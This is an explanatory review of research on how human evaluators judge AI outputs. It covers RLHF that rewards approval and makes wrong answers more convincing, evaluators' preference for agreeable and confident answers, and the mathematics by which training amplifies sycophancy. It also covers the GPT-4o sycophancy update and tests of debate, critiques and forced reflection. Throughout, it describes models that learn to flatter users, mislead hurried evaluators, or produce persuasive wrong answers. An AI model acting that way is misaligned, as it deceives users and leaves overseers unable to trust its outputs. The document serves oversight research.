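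*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and found that the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. On a test set about products for sale, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked became much more common. On political questions the increases were smaller, between 4 and 10 percentage points. The paper does not report how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

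*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that participants judged more AI answers to be correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Its main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share depends on how often the AI is wrong, so it isn't comparable with Wen and colleagues' rates. False trust was highest for explanations that argued only in favour of the answer. The experiment varied the explanation but not the load on participants.

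### Forty-five seconds for a mathematics solution

Hard-to-catch errors can arise without training on approval. To check this, Wen and colleagues also trained their models directly on true correctness, with human judgements on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and wrong acceptances increased far less than under the proxies. The explanations for passage questions were mostly unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, while for programs, evaluators' confidence matched the facts better. This is decent evidence that the proxies caused most of the increase in wrong acceptances in their experiment.

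In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Contractors judged each solution within a strict limit of 45 seconds. Before training, they could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they became slower and less accurate as training went on. The model had started solving each problem in several ways within one answer, and its text later became largely unintelligible. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where people most need to catch errors.

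Evaluators had the same 45 seconds for every solution, so longer solutions also left less time for each line. This experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the writing from that of time pressure.

Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for solutions that a much smaller model could check. Contractors found these solutions about as easy to judge as those from before training. The model was considerably more accurate than before training, but less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. In a pilot study, a version trained to write wrong but convincing solutions fooled more contractors as training progressed, though the researchers warn that the pilot may have been flawed.

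Both experiments used models that are now old, and Wen and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter models were small even in 2024. When a model can't answer a question, honesty brings it little approval, but a stronger model can often win approval by being right, as the repaired training run suggests. On questions that even a strong model can't answer, training again rewards it for making a wrong answer convincing, and its arguments are likely to be better than a weaker model's.

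None of these follow-ups gave the same outputs to both hurried and unhurried people, and the evaluator time required may be part of the reason. By the earlier estimate, detecting a ten-point interaction takes around 2,800 judgements of wrong outputs. If half of the evaluators had three minutes for each passage question and the other half had fifteen, those judgements would take about 420 hours, not counting judgements of correct outputs, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' entire human study.

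## What preference data show about agreeable and confident answers

Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to judge one output at a time. Preference data usually come from people who see a user's message with two answers side by side and pick the better one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, participants chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. They could explain their choice in an optional note.

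Such choices are noisy. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard and there were no ties, each judgement would have matched the person's usual preference about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

### From choices to rewards

A reward model gives every answer a score, r. Developers commonly train it with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B:

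P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people chose A with probability p, and nothing else influenced the scores, the model would learn this gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If evaluators choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model learns to score the wrong answer ln 1.5, or about 0.41, above the right one. Collecting more comparisons only makes this estimate more precise, because the data don't record which answer was right.

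Random mistakes alone can't make a wrong answer score higher than the right one. If attentive evaluators choose the right answer 80% of the time, it scores 1.39 higher on a log-odds scale. Replacing half of their judgements with coin flips reduces its win rate to 65% and its lead to 0.62. For the wrong answer to score higher, evaluators have to share a preference for something about it, such as its confidence or its agreement with the user.

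### How training enlarges a small gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when developers train a language model on such a reward. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear.) RLHF commonly rewards high scores and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

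new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the wrong one by e^(β × gap). If the model originally gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, a gap of 0.41 has these effects:

| β | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
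| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

So when evaluators prefer an answer 60–40, the model can end up giving it almost every time. Developers can also skip this training, have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. In the two-answer example, at least one of sixteen answers is wrong 97% of the time, and one is enough for a wrong answer to be kept. The strength of the preference makes no difference here, so a 51% preference for the wrong answer would do as much damage as a 90% one.

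Real answers get different scores for many reasons, and Shapira and colleagues prove a more general condition. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the model's original answers, it is positively correlated with e^(β × reward), where β is larger for harder training. Under light training, this depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Harder training gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the result.

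For example, suppose that half of a model's answers correct the user and all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and nine in ten of those score 0 while one in ten scores 4. The agreeing answers average only 0.4. With β at 0.2, their share falls slightly, from 50% to 48%, but with β at 1, it rises to 70%. A reward model that usually scores honest corrections higher can therefore still make a model more sycophantic if a few flattering answers score extremely well.

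The shift also depends on how unsure the model was originally. It is proportional to the original share of agreeing answers multiplied by the original share of correcting ones, so a model that nearly always corrects a particular mistake will barely change. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. According to their theory, training enlarges a leaning in the reward but doesn't create it, so whether evaluators have such a leaning is a separate question.

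### Agreement with the user in published comparisons

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 assess the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's stated views. They then used these assessments to fit a regression that predicted which answer the evaluator had chosen. Its predictions were correct for 71.3% of new comparisons, about the same as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

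Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the evaluator's choice, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Evaluators also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which is small, but according to Shapira, training can amplify it.

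The regression uses GPT-4's labels for which answer was more truthful. If GPT-4 labeled a confident false answer as more truthful and the evaluator also believed it, the analysis would count the evaluator's choice as a preference for truth. Users are often right, so a preference for answers that agree with them in ordinary conversations doesn't necessarily mean evaluators prefer wrong answers.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a test in which agreeing was supposed to be wrong every time. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that the model Claude 2 assigned to each being true. They imagined a user stating each misconception and asking for a comment. There were three kinds of reply: a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"; a correction with an explanation; and a paragraph arguing for the misconception, written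 by a model instructed to deceive people subtly. To make these paragraphs more persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored persuasive falsehoods above corrections without explanations 95% of the time. When the corrections included explanations, the model usually scored them above the falsehoods, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehoods higher 45% of the time.

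Five crowdworkers also compared each falsehood with the explained correction, for a total of 1,330 judgements. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. (Sharma and colleagues plot these rates but don't give the numbers.) The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no belief of their own to defend. Flattery therefore can't easily explain their mistakes, and they seem to have found the arguments convincing.

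Some of the hardest misconceptions are debatable, though, such as the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that junk food has made human diets worse. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some items may be true. If so, a few of the apparent mistakes were reasonable judgements.

The experiment varied the difficulty of the misconceptions and, for the reward model, whether the correction came with an explanation. It did not vary time or workload. A harder misconception resembles a complex case in some ways, but people mostly lacked knowledge, which extra attention wouldn't have supplied. The crowdworkers were instructed not to check facts elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues report no time limit, and without other sources, more time would have helped mainly those who already knew something about the subject.

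The Claude 2 reward model was used to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic model, and about 75% of its picks for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. A judge that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. With an ordinary model, however, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Some kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 and others did not, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage began.

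### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes evaluators miss factual errors. They had several models answer how-to questions, write product descriptions and summarise news articles. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive, told them to sound cautious and uncertain, or gave no direction on tone. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

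| Tone | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error | Minimum share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It assumes that the sample was typical and that every error the crowdworkers marked was real. If some were false alarms, the crowdworkers missed even more errors than the column shows. The figure is close to a wrong-acceptance rate, but each answer's mark combined the verdicts of several people, so one worker might have spotted an error and been outvoted by three who had not.

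The crowdworkers marked fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, though the assertive answers probably contained at least as many. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 14 faulty answers out of 57 with an assertive tone and 6 out of 48 with a cautious one. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the assertive answers may not really have contained more errors.

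People who rated the answers for overall quality also preferred the assertive ones, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality ratings, although good answers may simply have sounded more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues checked which of ten kinds of error lowered the quality ratings. Refusing to answer lowered them most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request had much smaller effects. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score refusals lower than made-up answers.

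The crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected their search for errors. As an attention check, some pairs included an answer to a different question. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. People may likewise assume that the facts in an answer are right because it looks good.

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers and kept the task the same, so their experiment is about persuasiveness and not load.

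### The penalty for admitting doubt

Evaluators who trust confident answers may also penalize hesitant ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared the wording of chosen and rejected texts in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, which suggests that evaluators disliked expressions of doubt. They did not favor expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain" either, which appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones.

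This is consistent with Hosking's results, because a plain statement already sounds confident. In another of Zhou's experiments, 25 people read the beginning of an AI's answer to an obscure question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as they relied on expressions of certainty. When the AI hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

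A separate group of 25 people played 50 rounds with an AI that was sometimes confidently wrong, and learned after each round whether they had made a good decision. They accepted its confident wrong answers 73% of the time. This experiment also varied the wording of the answers but not the participants' workload.

The reward model penalized hedging much more than the evaluators did. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges means that people would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. In the actual comparisons, they chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. But Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model on openings such as "I think it's", with no answer attached, so the scores may not predict how it would score complete answers.

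Some dislike of hedging is reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models to express their confidence, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the answers that expressed certainty. Evaluators who can't check the answers do better to choose the more confident one, if confidence is at least somewhat related to accuracy. But training on those choices makes models sound confident whether or not their answers are correct, so confidence no longer helps evaluators choose. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured high stated confidence regardless of the quality of the answer.

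### Newer reward models

These studies used models that are now several generations old. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) repeated such tests on five open reward models, four of them close to the best available. All five still scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

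They also tested what happened when the user suggested an answer. To rule out uncertainty as the explanation, they used only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model then favoured the user's suggestion. It also gives d' and c, calculated from those rates as they would be for a human evaluator.

| Reward model | Favoured right suggestion | Favoured wrong suggestion | d' | c |
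|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 60% | 63% | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% | 1.17 | −0.41 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% | 1.74 | −0.37 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% | 2.46 | −0.51 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58% | 2.44 | −1.43 |

The DeBERTa model is the one Zhou and colleagues had tested. The newer models are better, but a reward model that favours a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time, on questions it can answer, still trains other models to be sycophantic. The last two rows have almost the same d', so AllenAI's model distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones about as well as Skywork's did, but it had a much stronger bias towards the user's suggestion. A developer who tested only whether the reward model recognised correct suggestions would have picked AllenAI's, which did this almost perfectly.

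Fein and colleagues largely corrected a reward model's bias against hedged answers. They found the direction in its internal activations that distinguished hedged from plain answers, and removed it before the model computed its score. The same method failed for sycophancy, because they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. That makes sense if agreement and correctness are correlated in the training data, as they will be whenever users are mostly right.

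Correcting one bias can also produce another. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose training data was designed to stop them favouring long answers, now sometimes scored concise wrong answers above long correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this is a general risk when a reward model relies on several superficial features that tend to occur together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced such biases to the training data and reduced them by adding examples that penalised the unwanted feature, though average miscalibration fell by only 6.9%.

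All five of Fein's models are open and have at most about eight billion parameters, so they may not resemble the reward models that leading AI companies use internally.

Preference data are probably not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objected was largely absent from models trained only to predict text, and present in every version with later training. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. But later training includes imitating example conversations as well as learning from preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which training models to imitate warmer conversations,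 without any preference data, increased their affirmation of users' false beliefs by about 40%.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

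*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The episode is therefore good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate their effect. In an earlier statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on having focused "too much on short-term feedback".

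OpenAI's checks before the release also relied on users' approval. The company gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. If training had fitted the model to users' approval, this was to be expected, and measuring approval again was unlikely to reveal that approval was the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company did not yet have a specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

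A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so if evaluators accept answers more readily under load, as the series of fifty biographies suggested, this should affect thumbs-up ratings more directly than comparisons. OpenAI's account does not report how long users spent on an answer before rating it, or how many of the answers they approved were wrong.

### How long evaluators take

None of these studies of preference data varied how much time evaluators had or how many judgements they had to make, but *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how to simulate individual evaluators, recorded how long 21 people took to judge 100 items in each of two datasets. The median judgement took 48 seconds in one dataset and 47 in the other, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 190 words, with none left to check anything.

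*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports a far slower task, in which evaluators spent 419 seconds on each comparison because the questions were deliberately hard and both answers were long. Also asking them to mark the passages they liked and disliked added only 9% to the time. The tasks were so different that the contrast with the 47-second judgements doesn't show that anyone was hurrying, since a short time may mean either a careless evaluator or an easy comparison.

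Pay also indicates how fast people work. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than about two minutes and 46 seconds. In that time, the worker had to read the prompt and both answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error. The instructions also told workers to look up factual claims on Wikipedia or Google. A worker who spent ten minutes on each pair, which may be what proper fact-checking takes, would have earned £3.60 an hour.

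These workers had no time limit, but a fixed payment per pair has a similar effect because every extra minute of checking lowers their hourly pay. This may partly explain why they missed so many errors. The pay was the same for every tone, so it can't explain why they missed more errors in assertive answers, unless hurrying strengthens the influence of tone. To test this, Hosking and colleagues would have had to vary the pay or the time as well.

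Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that evaluators' state while they work systematically changes what they reward. They focus mainly on stress and distressing material, but their argument also applies to hurry and fatigue. Paid evaluators often work for contractors, under shared incentives and monitoring. If those conditions bias many evaluators in the same direction, checking whether they agree with each other won't reveal the bias.

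The paper doesn't test this hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful content, with less about people who compare answers. They also point out that preference datasets usually omit how long people had been working, what breaks they took and their workload. Timestamps are often available, but identifiers for individual evaluators are less reliable, and without them it is hard to tell one tired person from a series of different people.

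None of the datasets described here records both the time of each judgement and whether the judgement was correct. They show that evaluators, whose workload is mostly unknown, prefer agreeable and confident answers and dislike doubt, but they don't show that workload causes these preferences.

### What load would do to the learned reward

If hurry only makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as in most of the main experiments, their choices move towards 50–50. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the right answer's lead in score then shrinks, and any other tendency the evaluators share, such as a liking for agreement, has relatively more influence on the result. The data become less useful for training, but hurry alone doesn't give the wrong answer a higher score than the right one.

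If hurried people also rely more on a confident tone, the result can reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unhurried evaluators choose a confident wrong answer 40% of the time and hurried ones 70%. When a share h of the comparisons comes from hurried evaluators, the wrong answer wins this often:

0.40 + 0.30h

This passes 50% when h is more than one third, and the reward model then starts to score the wrong answer higher than the right one. A change in working conditions that affected a minority of judgements could therefore reverse what the model learns from a close comparison.

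To find out whether time pressure makes evaluators rely more on tone or mainly makes them less able to tell which answer is right, a developer would have to give the same pairs of answers to evaluators with randomly assigned time limits. The wrong answer would need to be confident in some pairs and hedged in others, and the developer would calculate the reward gap separately for each combination of tone and time limit. If evaluators with the short limit choose the confident wrong answer more often and the hedged one less often, time pressure has increased the influence of tone. If they choose both at rates closer to 50%, it has mainly made them worse at recognising the right answer. Time logs alone couldn't distinguish these effects, even if the correct answer to every comparison were known, because people usually take longer over hard comparisons and also get more of them wrong. Slow judgements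 could therefore look less accurate than fast ones even if every evaluator would have done better with more time.

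## Aids for the evaluator: debate, critiques and forced reflection

Employers often can't give evaluators more time, so researchers have looked for aids that help them use the time they have better. Debates and critiques give the evaluator objections to consider, while other designs hide or delay the AI's verdict. Most of these aids also give evaluators more to read or do, which is a drawback when time is short.

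### Two advocates or one adviser

In a debate, two people or AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

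Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters and advisers, many of them from a university debate team, had the whole story and could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and stop whenever they liked, though each extra round slightly lowered their score.

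| | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 84% | 2.7 |
| One human adviser | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two AI debaters (GPT-4) | 78% | 3.8 |
| One AI adviser (GPT-4) | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, debate was significantly better (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference, mainly because GPT-4 was less convincing when it argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded the judge in only 13% of those cases, compared with 40% for human advisers.

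Judges had unlimited time, and Michael and colleagues report session length in rounds rather than minutes. By that measure, debates were 68% as long as consultancies, but each round of debate contained more text. Multiplying the average text per round by the number of rounds gives a figure nearer 89%, so debate probably reduced judges' reading by about a tenth rather than a third.

Judges' mistakes suggest how time pressure could weaken debate. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. That is only about six debates, but a judge with a long queue has good reason to stop early.

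*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. The expert wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a 900-word limit. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

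Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements and mention over a thousand hours of judging, but they don't give separate times for debate and consultancy. If the hours cover all the judgements, each took more than nine minutes on average, three times what Wen and colleagues allowed for a passage question.

Khan and colleagues also varied persuasiveness, using AI judges. The judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more. So persuasive writing needn't lead judges to accept more wrong answers if someone equally persuasive argues the other side. The result depends partly on the software that verified quotations. AI judges did worse when the experts could argue without quoting, since lies were then harder to expose.

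A single adviser may be most dangerous for people who haven't formed a view. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of their first answer, models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false answers. False answers did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the true one. A hurried evaluator has less chance to become confident of an answer before reading the AI's explanation.

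### Debate when the judge can read the source

Debate has been much less useful to evaluators who can look at the source document, as many can. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges saw one argument for each answer and, according to Michael and colleagues, could also read the passage for 90 seconds. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate.

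The same group then added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could see the passage and some relevant extracts. Without arguments, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong answer 17.1% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments, the figures were 72.8% right and 20.4% wrong. Counterarguments had no effect, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

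Five minutes was a fairly generous limit, since the better judges in a pilot study had typically taken 73 seconds to read the first arguments and answer, and just under two minutes once they could see the passage. Everyone had the same limit, so the experiment can't show how time pressure affects debate. It does suggest a drawback, because reading the arguments leaves less time for the passage. A reviewer with three minutes and a long document is probably closer to Parrish's judges than to Michael's.

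Newer studies mostly find that debate helps judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it on claims about COVID-19. The reported shares imply that, among judges with mainstream beliefs who were right at first, about 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing a single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy on questions about scientific discoveries rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). The paper also says that the benefit carried over to related topics, but that gain was smaller and far from statistically significant (p = 1.0).

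*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

### Critiques written by a model

A critique points out faults in an answer, and the evaluator can use, edit or ignore it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave model-written critiques to people assessing answers. They found more faults than people without critiques, including more serious ones, and took hardly any longer. Critiques therefore give an evaluator with a queue more help for the time spent than debate does.

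They also gave the answers lower ratings. That could mean they had become better at recognising bad answers, or that a list of faults makes any answer look worse. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how often people reject good answers after reading critiques. People edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The rest may have been sound, but a critique is also a fluent explanation from an AI, and a busy evaluator may accept it unchecked.

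False alarms are a known problem with critiques of computer code. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise code written by other models (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). When the code contained naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

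So the humans helped mostly by weeding out false alarms, which takes time. In an invented example, 10 of 100 code changes are faulty, and a critic flags 8 of those and 18 of the sound ones. At two minutes per flag, checking them all takes 52 minutes, and about seven flags in ten turn out to be false. A reviewer with less time could reject sound code, as the medical students left out safe medicines after a false alert, or start dismissing flags, as clinicians dismissed reminders. Both studies of critiques compared people with and without a critic, but neither compared people who had different amounts of time.

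### Evidence without a verdict

Another option is to show evaluators the evidence an AI gathers but hide its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people checking facts in sentences written by Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate". The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low, and its verdict was right for 60.5% of them. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output or none, so the experiment varied the explanation but not the workload.

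The table shows how often people's answers matched the assistant's verdict. People in the first two rows never saw the verdict, so they reached any matching answer on their own.

| Shown to the evaluator | Matched right verdicts (H) | Matched wrong verdicts (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 39% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 36% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | 55% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

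The 55% is calculated from that group's overall accuracy, and the wrong matches also include the few "can't confidently assess" answers. Quotations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding the reasoning and verdict mainly made them more willing to agree with the assistant, and they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People who saw only a verdict also seemed to do slightly worse in those cases, but the difference was not significant.

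One group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a short debate. They were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help. Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored the text because there was so much of it.

People also took much longer with quotations than with no help. Across all ten groups, they checked about 14 sentences an hour, or roughly one every four minutes. They were told to put quality before quantity and had no time limit per sentence. Under a short limit, the advantage of evidence might disappear because people wouldn't have time to read it, although they still couldn't rely on a verdict they hadn't seen.

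The benefit also depended on experience. When Jain and colleagues later tested a more practised group on the uncertain sentences, quotations no longer helped. Those who saw everything, including the assistant's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for people working alone.

### Making people think before they accept

Medicine and aviation have long used procedures that interrupt a quick decision. A doctor may have to pause for a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers have adapted these "cognitive forcing functions" for AI advice, for instance by asking people why a suggestion might be wrong.

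Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people. One made people answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. Together, the three designs significantly reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with two ordinary ways of presenting an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. An employer may therefore find that the reviewers who most need these designs gain least from them and dislike them most.

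Forced reflection is the only aid that researchers have clearly tested both with and without time pressure. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, having to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion still protected people with a timer from accepting wrong suggestions, at least in a puzzle where everyone could work out an answer.

Forced reflection takes time, and twenty extra seconds on each of 180 outputs adds up to an hour. Swaroop and colleagues suggest a more selective approach, based on an exploratory analysis. How often people followed bad advice in the first half of a session predicted how often they did so in the second half. Those who seldom followed it were more accurate with AI help than people working alone or the AI by itself, while those who often followed it were not. An organisation could therefore slow down only the reviewers who often follow bad advice.

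### Giving uncertain cases more time

Organisations can also choose which outputs get extra time. Rastogi and colleagues studied this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), using the theory of anchoring and adjustment, which holds that a person starts from the AI's answer and moves away from it as reasons to do so come to mind. Moving away takes effort, so a person who runs out of time stays too close to the AI's answer. Their first experiment varied the time people had, and according to Swaroop and colleagues, more time brought people's predictions closer to their own knowledge. The second tested a strategy of giving more time to cases where the AI is less sure.

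An invented example shows when this works. A reviewer has 60 minutes for 60 outputs, 12 of which are wrong. Each minute spent on a wrong output gives a 20% chance of noticing an error that the reviewer hasn't yet noticed, so the chance of catching it within t minutes is:

q(t) = 1 − 0.8^t

That is 20% after one minute and 59% after four. The reviewer can spend one minute on each of the 60 outputs, or spend four minutes on each of the 15 with the lowest model confidence and approve the other 45 without reading them.

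| | Errors among the 15 | Caught, one minute each | Caught, four minutes on the 15 | Wrong-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's doubts are informative | 9 of 12 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 80% → 56% |
| Model is confidently wrong | 2 of 12 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 80% → 90% |

Concentrating the time on 15 outputs catches more errors if those outputs contain more than about 34% of them (20% divided by 59%). Picking 15 at random would capture 25% on average, so selecting by the model's uncertainty only has to be somewhat better than chance. The threshold is higher if errors are easy to spot. If one minute caught 60% of them, the 15 outputs would have to contain about 62% of the errors, because the extra minutes would add little.

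Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on most of their 1,918 sentences and used people's judgements only for the 280 least certain. Accuracy rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 91.3% when people judged those 280 with the help of quotations. But the reported accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280. Even perfect reviewers would have missed the other 125 or so, about 53% of the total, because they were in sentences where the AI was confident and nobody checked.

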